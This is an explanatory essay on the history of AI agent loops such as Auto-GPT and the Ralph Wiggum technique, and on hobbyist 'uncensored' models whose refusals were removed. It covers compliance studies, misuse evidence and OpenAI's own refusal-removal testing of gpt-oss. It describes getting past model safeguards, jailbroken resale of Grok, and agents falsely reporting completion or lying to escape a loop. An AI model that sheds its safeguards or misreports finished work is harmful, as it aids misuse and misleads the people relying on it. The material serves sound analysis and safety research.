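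Nobody published a success rate, so the common judgement that most runs failed rests on users' complaints. Those complaints are believable given how the programs worked. GPT-4's standard context window held about 8,000 tokens, so a long run depended on the database to return the right notes. OpenAI had not trained the model to pursue a goal over dozens of actions. The programs also had no reliable test of whether a task was finished, so the model could report success too early or keep adding tasks.

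Failure could also be expensive. OpenAI charged three cents per thousand input tokens, so a prompt that filled the context window cost about 24 cents, and 200 of them cost $48, excluding output. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist quoted by Kahn, considered accidental bills the most immediate risk, though he could also easily imagine such agents becoming hard to control.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

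Gwern's formula for multiplication in a fantasy game, P<sup>n</sup>, also gives an agent's chance of finishing a task if one failed step ruins the run. For 20 steps:

- at 95 per cent reliability, 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36, so 36 per cent of runs finish;
- at 99 per cent, 0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.82, so 82 per cent finish.

If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, a run has about an even chance of completing 13 steps. At 99 per cent, it has the same chance of completing 69. A model that seems only slightly better in conversation can therefore handle tasks several times as long.

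The formula assumes independent errors, and real runs can finish more or less often than it predicts. Errors often share a cause. If a misunderstood goal spoiled every step in 5 per cent of runs and the rest went perfectly, each step would still be 95 per cent reliable, but 95 per cent of runs would finish. But reliability may also fall during a run as old text fills the context window, and then fewer than 36 per cent would finish.

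The formula also leaves out recovery. Suppose a test catches every failed step and the agent gets one more try with the same 95 per cent chance. Each step then succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of 20-step runs finish, with no improvement in the model. But a second try is useless if the model lacks the skill for that step, and a bad result that no test catches goes into the agent's notes, where later steps build on it. Agent loops later did best in programming in large part because a compiler or a set of tests can reject bad work automatically.

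### The loop was older than Auto-GPT

Researchers built agent loops before hobbyists did. In December 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model issued a command to search, follow a link or save a quotation, received the resulting page, and issued another command, until it issued a command to stop or reached a limit. In October 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues, at Princeton and Google, published ReAct, which got similar behaviour from prompting. They gave the model a few examples that cycled through a written thought, an action and its result, and the model continued in that format.

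The closest precedent came from safety testing. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. The testers found it ineffective at gathering resources and replicating on its own. OpenAI described the test in the documents it published with GPT-4, about two weeks before Auto-GPT appeared.

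People following the field at the time saw all of this work as related. Konwinski's *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (2023) included Auto-GPT and BabyAGI alongside ReAct, OpenAI's plugins and the agents in LangChain, an open-source programming library.

So the hobbyist use came first only in a narrower sense. Auto-GPT made the loop available to anyone with an OpenAI account, and its continuous mode let them run it unattended. It also showed that many people wanted such a tool, even one that mostly didn't work. That demand could have influenced the labs, but they had other reasons to think agents would sell. Kahn notes that Adept and Inflection, two start-ups building commercial assistants, had already raised $415 million and $225 million respectively.

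### The labs' own agents, 2024–2025

The labs' agent products appeared about eighteen months later. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", in which Claude looks at screenshots and moves the cursor. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which worked in a web browser. In February Anthropic introduced Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs software from the command line. OpenAI launched its counterpart, Codex CLI, in April, as *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) confirms.

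These products used the same basic loop as Auto-GPT, but their models were very different. By then the labs were using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train models on tasks with many steps. A hobbyist with an OpenAI account could not have done that training. The labs could also draw on WebGPT, ReAct and their own safety tests, and no known citation or borrowed code links the products to Auto-GPT or BabyAGI. It is unclear whether the labs took anything from these hobbyist projects, and the core of the method more probably came from research.

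The new agents still needed someone nearby. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that Claude Code would solve part of a long problem and then stop to ask a question or report its status. *The coming loop* distinguishes the loop inside a coding agent, which runs until the model treats the task as done, from a second loop around the agent, which sends it back to work. An independent developer got ahead of the labs on this second loop.

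### Ralph Wiggum

Geoffrey Huntley, an experienced open-source developer who had moved to rural Australia to raise goats, wrote that outer loop as a line of shell script, a language for typed computer commands. By his account, as AI Engineer (2026) summarizes it, he got the idea from watching engineers at the software company Canva prompt a model over and over. A program could do that repeated prompting instead. He called the loop Ralph Wiggum, after the dim and cheerful boy in *The Simpsons*. He also told LinearB that "ralph" is slang for vomiting, and that he felt like vomiting when he saw where software development was going.

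Sources give different months for its origin because they date different events. VentureBeat puts the invention in roughly May 2025. Dexter Horthy, who runs the software firm HumanLayer, saw Huntley present it to about 15 people on 19 June, and Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, dates the public blog post to July. The version in that post was:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | npx --yes @sourcegraph/amp ; done`

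The first part means "repeat forever". The middle part reads a file of instructions and passes it to Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. When the agent finishes, the shell starts it again with the same instructions. Other users run Claude Code instead of Amp. VentureBeat writes that Huntley fed all of the model's output, including errors, back into the next pass, but this line sends only the instruction file. Earlier work carries over to the new session through what the last one left on disk, including the code, any notes, and the record of past changes.

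The loop deliberately restarts with an empty context window because a long session collects failed attempts and irrelevant output, which compete with the instructions for the model's attention. Huntley's *everything is a ralph loop* describes a single process that does one task per loop, so each task gets a clean window. This also addresses the compounding errors that come from a filling window, but mistakes saved in the code still carry over.

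Huntley's showpiece was a programming language, which he describes in *i ran Claude in a loop for three months*. He asked Claude for a language like Google's Go but with Gen Z slang as its keywords, so that "slay" defines a function and "yeet" imports a library. He had never written a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Claude produced one that worked on Mac, Linux and Windows, along with what he called wild and incomplete library packages. He thought more loops could fix the remaining problems if people with compiler experience wrote the prompts.

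Horthy's trials are useful because he liked the technique and still reported the failures. In August 2025 he spent about an hour writing coding standards, then left a loop to make a codebase conform to them. The loop ran for six hours and the team liked the result, but other changes made in the meantime conflicted with it, and they never merged it. For another project, he had one loop write the specifications and a second build from them, and read neither the specifications nor the code. He wrote that the output "sucked". Huntley called it "overbaking" when a loop runs too long and the agent starts adding things like post-quantum cryptography.

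The technique spread widely at the end of 2025, along with stories about its results. VentureBeat repeats one from the documentation of Anthropic's plugin, in which a developer completed a $50,000 contract for $297 in model fees. That figure leaves out other costs, including the developer's time. At a hackathon run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, a team left an agent looping overnight and had six code repositories by morning, though the number of repositories doesn't measure their quality. Someone other than Huntley launched a cryptocurrency called $RALPH.

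### Anthropic's plugin

By December 2025, Anthropic had publicly released an official Ralph Wiggum plugin for Claude Code, after first distributing it on an internal marketplace. *Ralph Wiggum Plugin*, the plugin's documentation, names Huntley, quotes his description of Ralph as a loop in the Bash shell, and calls the plugin an implementation of his technique. Anthropic renamed the plugin Ralph Loop within a few weeks on legal guidance about the "Wiggum" trademark, according to lyzno1 (2026) in *chore*, a developer's note about updating another project to match.

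Unlike the shell line, the plugin uses a "stop hook", a script that runs when Claude tries to end its session. The script blocks the exit and sends the original prompt again. The user can choose a phrase, such as "DONE", that Claude must write when it has finished, and can set a maximum number of iterations. In May 2026 Anthropic also built /goal, a command with the same purpose, into Claude Code itself.

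| | Huntley's shell loop | Anthropic's plugin | Claude Code's /goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Outside the agent | Inside one session | Inside one session |
| What the next pass starts with | The instruction file and the files on disk | The same prompt, added to the conversation so far | The conversation so far and a reason for continuing |
| Who decides the work is finished | The user | The working model, by writing the agreed phrase | A second model |
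| Limit on length | None | Optional number of iterations | Optional limit on turns or time |

Experienced users objected to the plugin's use of a single session. When a session fills its context window, Claude Code summarizes the earlier conversation, and *Ralph Wiggum (and why Claude Code's implementation isn't it)* argues that the summary can lose critical information. Horthy thought Anthropic had missed the point, which he saw as dividing work into small pieces with separate context windows. He considered running forever incidental. He also found that the plugin failed in cryptic ways unless he turned off Claude Code's permission prompts, and that deleting its state file at the wrong moment broke Claude in that project. Wojcik (2026), in *I mostly stopped using Ralph*, makes the same complaint about the plugin, but had also lost interest in the original and rarely found the loop useful.

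VentureBeat credited Huntley with proving the loop possible, but it went too far in concluding that Anthropic had proved the loop could be safe. An iteration limit caps the bill, but it's optional and doesn't stop the agent from deleting the wrong files on its second pass. In the same article, VentureBeat advises users to run the loop in a disposable virtual machine for that reason.

Anthropic therefore absorbed Ralph's name and its persistence, but whether it absorbed the core of the technique is open to argument. The plugin lacks the fresh start, which Horthy considers the core. It was still popular, with 196,527 installs shown on Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* page in 2026, although that count doesn't distinguish people who use it nightly from those who tried it once.

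### "Trust the process"

The plugin checks for the agreed phrase but cannot independently verify that it is true, so a model could stop early by writing "DONE". To address this, Anthropic tells Claude in the instructions that "you MUST NOT output a false promise statement", even if it believes the task is impossible or has run too long. The instructions end by telling Claude to trust the process.

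*Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It*, a post on LessWrong, objected to the plugin on the model's behalf. Its author found the idea of being stuck in a loop on an impossible request terrifying, and thought the plugin's wording broke Anthropic's public commitments to Claude. Claude Opus 4.5, asked to review the plugins for welfare concerns, described the language as a "weaponization of its commitment to honesty". It gave a similar answer every time the author tried. But the author had asked whether there were plugins Claude would feel uncomfortable working under. That question invites a complaint, so the repeated answers are weak evidence about what the model would volunteer, let alone about whether it has any welfare to protect.

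The objection has a practical side that doesn't depend on the model's welfare. If a task turns out to be impossible and the user has set no limit, the model keeps spending the user's money unless it lies to end the loop. An instruction against lying makes that lie less likely, and so makes continued spending more likely.

The author filed an issue asking Anthropic to change the wording, and the post mentions no reply. The later /goal command removes much of the problem. According to Anthropic's documentation, a separate model reads the conversation after each turn and judges the goal to be not yet met, met, or impossible. A verdict of "impossible" ends the loop, so the working model no longer has to make a false statement to get out. The evaluator cannot run commands or open files, so it still depends on what the working model has shown. The documentation does not connect this design to the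 complaint.

In June 2026 the author added an update to *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It* after asking a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to try /goal. The model's report was mostly favourable, but it said that when it explicitly asked to stop, the loop sent it back to work without acknowledging the request. The model suggested that users who leave a goal unattended add a clause allowing Claude to document why the goal can't be achieved.

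### Ralph inside the labs

Lab staff also used the idea in their own work. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote a loop that launches a new Claude session whenever the last one ends, restoring the fresh start that the plugin had dropped. He remarked that the loop should look familiar to anyone who had seen Ralph. Sixteen agents ran it in parallel to write a C compiler. After nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, they had produced a compiler of 100,000 lines that could build the Linux kernel.

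Carlini put most of his effort into tests, because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. The agents could work in parallel while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so all sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's work. Extra agents didn't help until Carlini used an established compiler for most of the kernel's files, which gave each agent a different part to debug. Even then, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini, who used to test companies' security for a living, was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never personally checked.

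*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product of about a million lines of code without writing any by hand. Codex revises each change until the agents reviewing it approve it, which Lopopolo says is "effectively" a Ralph Wiggum loop. Single runs often lasted more than six hours, frequently while the staff slept. Lopopolo's comparison shows that people at OpenAI knew the technique by February 2026, but not that the team took its method from it.

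OpenAI added a /goal command to Codex at the end of April, and Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, called it the company's version of the Ralph loop. Anthropic's command followed on 11 May, according to Inventive HQ. Osmani recalls in *Practical Loop Engineering* that developers were sharing homemade loops, including Ralph, before either company offered one. Neither company's guide to the command credits Huntley, so these are probable transfers. The case is stronger for Anthropic because it had already shipped his technique under the name he gave it.

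The labs added controls as they adopted agent loops. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* says that the user can pause a goal, that the goal stops when it reaches its budget, and that Codex may mark it complete only after checking evidence such as test results. If Codex continues without using any tool, the program suppresses the next automatic continuation to prevent looping without progress. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) advises setting an explicit cap on turns and running a small trial before a large run.

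Running models in loops has also become more normal. In early 2023, OpenAI had outside testers put GPT-4 in a loop to find out whether it was dangerous. Three years later, a loop was a command in the company's coding tool. The companies had better reasons for this change than a run of good luck, since the models had become far more reliable and the tools had budgets and completion checks. But budgets and completion checks mostly guard against wasted money and unfinished work, while the 2023 testers were worried about what an agent might do if it succeeded.

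In a debate at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair, Huntley and a partner defended loops against two sceptics, Horthy and another developer. According to AI Engineer's summary, the sceptics accepted leaving an agent alone on mechanical work that had a clear specification and good tests, but they objected to letting it decide whether it had built the right thing.

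## Models with their refusals removed, 2023–2026

In 2023, hobbyists began removing the refusals that developers had deliberately built into their models. Further training or direct editing of the weights can remove them. This practice differed from longer context windows and agent loops, which added capabilities that developers had no reason to keep out.

Meta announced its first LLaMA model in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, making the weights available to anyone. Hobbyists started fine-tuning LLaMA to hold conversations, often using ChatGPT's answers as training examples. Some of those answers were refusals, so the new models learned to refuse in much the same words.

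### Why people made them

In *Uncensored Models*, a 2023 blog post about four of his own releases, Eric Hartford objected to models inheriting OpenAI's values. American popular culture isn't the only culture, he wrote, and Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans each deserve a model of their own. He also argued that refusals interfere with lawful uses. A novelist may need help writing a murderer, and erotic role-play is legal whether or not other people approve of it. He wanted programs on his own computer to do what he asked without arguing, just as his toaster toasts when he wants it to. His last reason was technical. Someone who wants to build different values into a model needs a version without OpenAI's values to start from.

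Hartford did not think every model should have its refusals removed. He called OpenAI's safety training pretty good for general purposes, and thought public chatbots should resist questions about making bombs. One reader asked how Hartford could recognize a biased answer without bringing in a bias of his own. Another said the talk of justice was cover for wanting erotic role-play.

Users gave similar reasons. Most replies in the Hugging Face thread *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL* mocked the complaint in the title, but one argued that people should be free to choose their own values. Another user was puzzled because the supposedly uncensored model had just refused a request.

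The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, an early grant to continue his work without pressure for financial returns, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*. The firm did not disclose the amount. Hartford, the best-known producer of these models, is therefore only loosely a hobbyist, though most of the others are hobbyists.

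### How often uncensored models comply

A label on a download page is weak evidence of how a model behaves. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested how models labelled as uncensored respond to harmful requests. By 9 September 2025, the study had found 8,608 repositories (the folders in which people publish models) on Hugging Face whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". Sokhansanj then tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 requests that a safety-trained model should refuse, including requests for help with fraud, crime and election disinformation. Nearly all of the requests were made without a jailbreak attempt.

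The unmodified models complied, at least in part, with an average of 19.2 per cent of the requests, compared with 80.0 per cent for the modified models. For requests for harmful instructions, such as writing a message to trick someone into revealing a password, compliance rose from about zero to more than 75 per cent. Size made no consistent difference, and some models small enough to run on a good home computer complied as often as much larger ones.

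The gap is too large to be a sampling accident, but the two averages are less reliable. One of the five unmodified models complied with 39 per cent of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14 per cent. The sample of 20 modified models favoured large and recent models from each family. Some requests also tested Chinese rules on matters such as social stability, and answering those may break a censorship law without endangering anybody.

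GPT-5 judged the answers. As a check, Sokhansanj labelled 300 of them by hand, and GPT-5's labels for whether the model had complied matched 99.7 per cent of the time. Those of a weaker judge, Llama 3.3, matched only 68.3 per cent of the time, so an automated score depends heavily on which model does the scoring. Even a perfectly accurate compliance score would measure only the model's willingness to answer, not whether the scam would fool anyone or the malicious code would run.

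Lin, Li and colleagues ran a similar test with a different set of 55 requests in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025). Models they had identified as uncensored answered 69.3 per cent of the requests without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23.1 per cent for models with safeguards. The two teams used different requests and scoring methods but found roughly the same thing. Modified models usually comply, though they still refuse fairly often, as the puzzled user on Hugging Face had noticed.

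### Why the published totals differ

The third large study, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the AI security firm 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals (models whose refusals somebody had deliberately removed) and 8,164 repackaged copies of such models. Merged models and harmful datasets bring its Hugging Face total to 12,360.

News reports give other counts of these models. In May 2026 an NPR story, WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), counted over 6,000 on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. That count includes only models made with one method of removing refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives more than 6,500 for July, based on three labels that uploaders use.

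| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 8,608 | Sokhansanj | Repositories that match certain keywords, copies included, to September 2025 |
| 11,598 | Lin and colleagues | Models judged to lack safeguards, copies included, to July 2025 |
| 3,471 | 10a Labs | Originals only, January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| 12,360 | 10a Labs | Originals, copies, merged models and datasets, same period |
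| Over 6,000 | WYSU | Models altered by one method, May 2026 |
| Over 6,500 | Stokel-Walker | Models with any of three labels, July 2026 |

Copies account for most of the spread. Of the 11,598 models in Lin and colleagues' collection, 8,647 were compressed versions of others. That leaves 2,951, not far from the 3,471 originals in the later study, although the two counts cover different periods.

The studies also differ in which models they include. Lin and colleagues looked for any model without safeguards, including models that never had them. The most popular entry on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is a base model from the French company Mistral that had no refusals to remove. When Mistral released its first model in 2023, it praised open development as a way to fight censorship, and people who wanted unrestricted models celebrated, according to 404 Media. *Uncensored AI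 in the Wild* used "roleplay" as a search keyword, so it may have included role-play models that kept all their refusals.

All three studies used software to sort thousands of entries. Lin and colleagues mapped which models and training data each model derived from, then trained a classifier to infer the status of the unlabelled ones. The classifier was right about models 98.9 per cent of the time in their tests, but the correct answers came largely from the models' own descriptions, which the classifier also uses as input. As better evidence, they ran a sample of 84 supposedly uncensored models and judged them to be uncensored.

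10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 search results and discarded 30 per cent as irrelevant. No person checked the sorting, and the firm did not measure how many models GPT-5 missed or wrongly included, so the margin of error in its totals is unknown. The problem is worse for categories such as "malicious", where a classifier has to infer a model's purpose from a description that the developer may have written as a joke or to attract attention.

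Download figures can overstate or understate use. Hugging Face counts downloads of a repository, so a person who sets up a fresh rented computer every morning can add one each day, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to 50,000 customers adds only one in total. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads across the whole collection, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular unmodified model. The average reported by Lin and colleagues implies a total of about 179 million, largely because their list includes widely used base models. Neither total shows how many people use uncensored models, or for what.

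### Automation in late 2025

Until late 2025, removing refusals took some knowledge of how language models work internally. In November 2025, a developer released a program that automates the process. 10a Labs reports that producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. At those rates, more than 40% of the originals in the study date from after the release.

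The new program explains much of this rise but perhaps not all of it. It accounted for 55.5 per cent of the originals published in November and 54 per cent in early 2026. If it made a little over half of the 338, people were still publishing about 155 a month without it, well above the old rate of 89. Some of those may also have been made with the program, since the method is unknown for about a fifth of all originals. Developers also kept releasing new base models to modify, many of them Chinese. The Chinese share of new repositories in the study rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and then stayed near half.

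The number of known producers also grew, from roughly 640 to over 1,055, although 61 per cent of them published only one model. Academics also contributed to this know-how, as the newer approaches build on their studies of how models represent a refusal.

The larger supply of uncensored models did not clearly increase their use. Developers published about 30 applications built on these models each month on GitHub in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but the increase began in mid-2025, before the automated program existed. 10a Labs links the increase to easier installation, which may matter more to somebody building a chatbot than the number of models available.

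### Why copies outlast takedowns

Most of the copying is done for innocent technical reasons. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes if each weight uses 16 bits, which is too much for many home graphics cards. Storing each weight in 4 bits cuts that to about 4 gigabytes but lowers the model's quality somewhat. Volunteers make these compressed versions of many kinds of models and upload them in formats for different kinds of computer.

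10a Labs found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for each uncensored original, but the number varied widely. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Only 24 per cent of producers also repackage models. Three accounts made 52 per cent of all the copies. The busiest takes requests from the public. Another converts tens of thousands of models of every kind, and uncensored ones are a small part of its output.

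If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies remain under other people's accounts and may also be on sites that Hugging Face doesn't control. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other hosts, mostly on two Chinese ones. A takedown can therefore leave the model about as easy to get as before.

Three accounts made half the copies, so a host might try to act against those accounts instead. One of them disappeared from Hugging Face after the study's data collection, along with 936 copies. 10a Labs writes that those models persist elsewhere as further copies, though it gives no count. Closing the other two accounts would also remove many ordinary compressed models that people use on less powerful computers.

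The number of copies is a poor guide to demand. In Sokhansanj's data, compressed versions made up nearly half of the repositories but only about a tenth of the tracked downloads, so many copies may be files that hardly anyone wants. Copies still matter after a takedown, because one surviving file is enough to start the copying again.

Hugging Face's moderators mostly review models that users report. Lin and colleagues found that only 16.5 per cent of the models they identified carried a label warning of unsuitable content. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up, and questioned how it was applying its content policy. The developer of the automated program told NPR that he was already working to keep it available in case hosts begin removing such models.

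### From a hobbyist producer to Venice.ai

Venice.ai has sold access to AI models since 2024 and promotes its service as a private and uncensored alternative to the big chatbots. Its founder, Erik Voorhees, previously ran a cryptocurrency exchange. CPO Magazine notes that the company does not market the service to criminals, and says it has a natural market among people who think the major companies restrict more speech than safety requires.

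In 2025 Venice commissioned Hartford's project to make an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. According to the project's description on FriendliAI's product page, the two collaborated to make the most uncensored version of that model, and it became the default for all Venice users. The project also appeals to businesses by repeating the r/LocalLLaMA members' complaint that companies change commercial models without notice.

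OpenRouter (2025), a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, advertised the result as refusing 2.2 per cent of questions, against 71 per cent for Claude and 64 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. These rates depend on the questions chosen. Claude refuses far less often in ordinary work, so the test must have used questions that mainstream models tend to decline.

The commissioned model then spread back to hobbyists. 10a Labs counted 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face, some from the same accounts that copy amateur releases, and 77 GitHub repositories that use the model or Venice's service. Venice also sells a second model whose refusals were removed with the automated program of November 2025. Its catalogue of 144 models also includes products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

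This is a well-documented transfer from a hobbyist to a company. Hartford's releases came first, both Hartford and Venice describe the commission, and no other source for the model is plausible. A free download became a paid service and a default setting. But Venice is not a frontier lab, so the case does not show that the practice reached a frontier lab. Venice was also unusual for some time. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter.

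Smaller businesses often used models without permission. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, and 25 of them used at least one model whose licence did not allow that use.

### What the evidence says about harm

*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of cybercrime, found far more models advertised for adult role-play and storytelling than for hacking. Lin and colleagues sorted the models by the uses their makers advertised, and a model could have several. They counted 3,446 for adult role-play, 2,369 for adult storytelling and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. Of the 52 web applications, 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The study includes adult role-play and storytelling among its "cybercriminal activities", which makes the criminal share look much larger than most readers would expect.

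Some of the role-play is criminal. One subscription service in the study, with over 14,000 active users, reportedly hosted prompts for scenes of child sexual abuse. The service banned such prompts and had begun removing them, but users disguised new ones to evade the ban.

The two studies that looked at GitHub disagree about how much of what they found there is malicious:

- Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review the projects by hand. They called 14 of 229 malicious, or 6 per cent, and all 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling. They considered most of the rest benign.
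- 10a Labs classed 411 of 1,643 as explicitly malicious, or 25 per cent, including tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware. It put all the others in a category called "ambiguous".

The later study searched more widely and may have detected a real change, but it had no category for harmless applications. A program that summarizes documents would count as ambiguous if its developer had chosen an uncensored model. A malicious project on GitHub is also not in itself a crime. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, or around seven each.

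Criminals are interested in uncensored models. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings involving them on three underground forums. About two-thirds advertised applications, and in the rest experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for the paid crime chatbots. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* also describes criminals turning to uncensored models, as well as to purpose-built models and jailbreaks of mainstream products.

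How much these tools help is less certain. *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, a summary of a study by Lin and others, reports that AI services sold for writing malicious code and phishing messages mostly weren't very effective, although they may not need a high success rate to make money. WormGPT, the best known of them, went on sale in 2023 as a chatbot for cybercrime. It reportedly ran on a model that EleutherAI had published before ChatGPT came out and had never trained to refuse requests. Krebs on Security (2023) found that WormGPT's maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, had begun adding restrictions after customers tried to use it for ransomware and scams.

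An "uncensored" service may not be running a modified model. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that one service, which advertised to criminals in 2026, was reselling jailbroken access to Grok.

Evidence about terrorists' use of these models consists mainly of anecdotes and demonstrations. WYSU cites a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an explosives attack on a building. In April 2026 researchers from NCITE, a counterterrorism centre backed by the Department of Homeland Security, demonstrated such models to members of Congress. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) describes extremists as increasingly using them. NCITE (2026) repeated the demonstration on Capitol Hill before the September 11 anniversary. A live demonstration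 confirms the compliance tests' finding that a model will answer such requests, but it can't show how many extremists make them. Certo's *Unleashed AI*, in which a security company got Venice.ai to write malicious code on request, likewise shows what the model can be made to produce but not how many people use it that way.

None of these sources documents an attack that succeeded because a model's refusals were missing. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in 2026, treats such an attack as credible but yet to happen. To prove that removing refusals caused harm, an investigator would have to show that the attacker used a modified model and could not have got the same help from a search engine, a jailbreak or a model that never refused. Those alternatives exist, and CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*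 reports that three in five models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism. An uncensored model adds less to the extent that ordinary models already give such help.

The thin record of misuse is not very reassuring. Nobody monitors models on private machines, so an investigator would learn about misuse only from a seized computer or a confession. Most of the record also comes from years when the models were weaker. A 2026 model a few months behind the frontier might help a would-be attacker with tasks that a small 2023 model could not.

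### Legitimate uses and the replies to them

Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards help with cybersecurity research and with catching bad actors. A security team may need realistic attack code to test its own defences, and a model that won't write it is little use. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, which gave the alarming demonstrations, said that police could use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Slightly loosening a chatbot's safeguards would not meet these needs. But a public download is as useful to attackers as it is to professionals, who can instead identify themselves to a company and ask for special access. Special access also has drawbacks, since the company decides who qualifies and can see what they ask.

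Fiction is the largest lawful use, and partly loosening refusals might be enough for most of it. A crime writer's poisoner can be frightening without the dose being accurate, so a model could write the scene but refuse to check the chemistry. Hobbyists who remove all of a model's refusals get one that will do both. They could answer that they had no choice in 2023, when mainstream models also refused to write the scene. That argument gets weaker as the labs become more permissive.

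Hartford compared a model to a knife or a lighter, whose owner is responsible for what happens. He also asked GPT-4 for a rebuttal and published it in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. Its main objection was that he had condemned harmful uses without addressing the risk that other people would pursue them. He thought both sides had some validity but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct". The knife comparison does miss the risk from other people, because publishing a model also gives it to strangers, and Hartford can answer only for what he does with his own copy.

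The developer of the automated program compares AI to a search engine, a neutral tool for finding and processing information. Hunter's account of the demonstrations suggests a difference. Some modified models cheerfully praised the idea of building a bomb, which a search engine wouldn't do. Their cheerfulness struck him more than the information they gave, and he worried about its effect on someone with no other company.

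The same developer's main argument is about power. He told NPR that a few companies decide what AI may say to everyone else, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that will "lock in power structures forever". Companies and governments can use models without the refusals their customers get. But most of their advantage comes from better models and far more computing power, so an uncensored model on a laptop does little to reduce it. Such a model does let people ask questions without a company's permission or knowledge. People with honest reasons value that privacy, but it also makes misuse so hard to see.

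## Labs test for refusal removal and release less restrictive models, 2025–2026

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Thousands of uncensored models were already online, so the company could expect people to remove the refusals from gpt-oss too. Its researchers therefore did this themselves before the release to test what the altered model could do.

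### OpenAI attacks its own model

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this rate describes only the released model, whereas a determined attacker would alter it. They trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing and gave it extra training in biology or cybersecurity, two of the three areas in which OpenAI's published safety commitment, the Preparedness Framework, tracks severe risks. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because the model was not close to a dangerous level there.

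The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain an existing model but not build one like gpt-oss from scratch. Few hobbyists fit that description. The researchers wanted to know whether such an attacker could raise gpt-oss to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

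They compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The open-weight comparison helps assess how much risk a release would add, which is little if people can already download an equally capable model.

Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and scored lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, but on most tests an existing open-weight model came close to the version OpenAI planned to release.

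The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That many tries might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

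Removing refusals makes a model more dangerous if the refusals were hiding knowledge it already had, but doesn't add skills the model lacks. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human experts' baseline. On the cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss had never refused, and it failed because it managed its time badly and gave up on promising approaches too soon.

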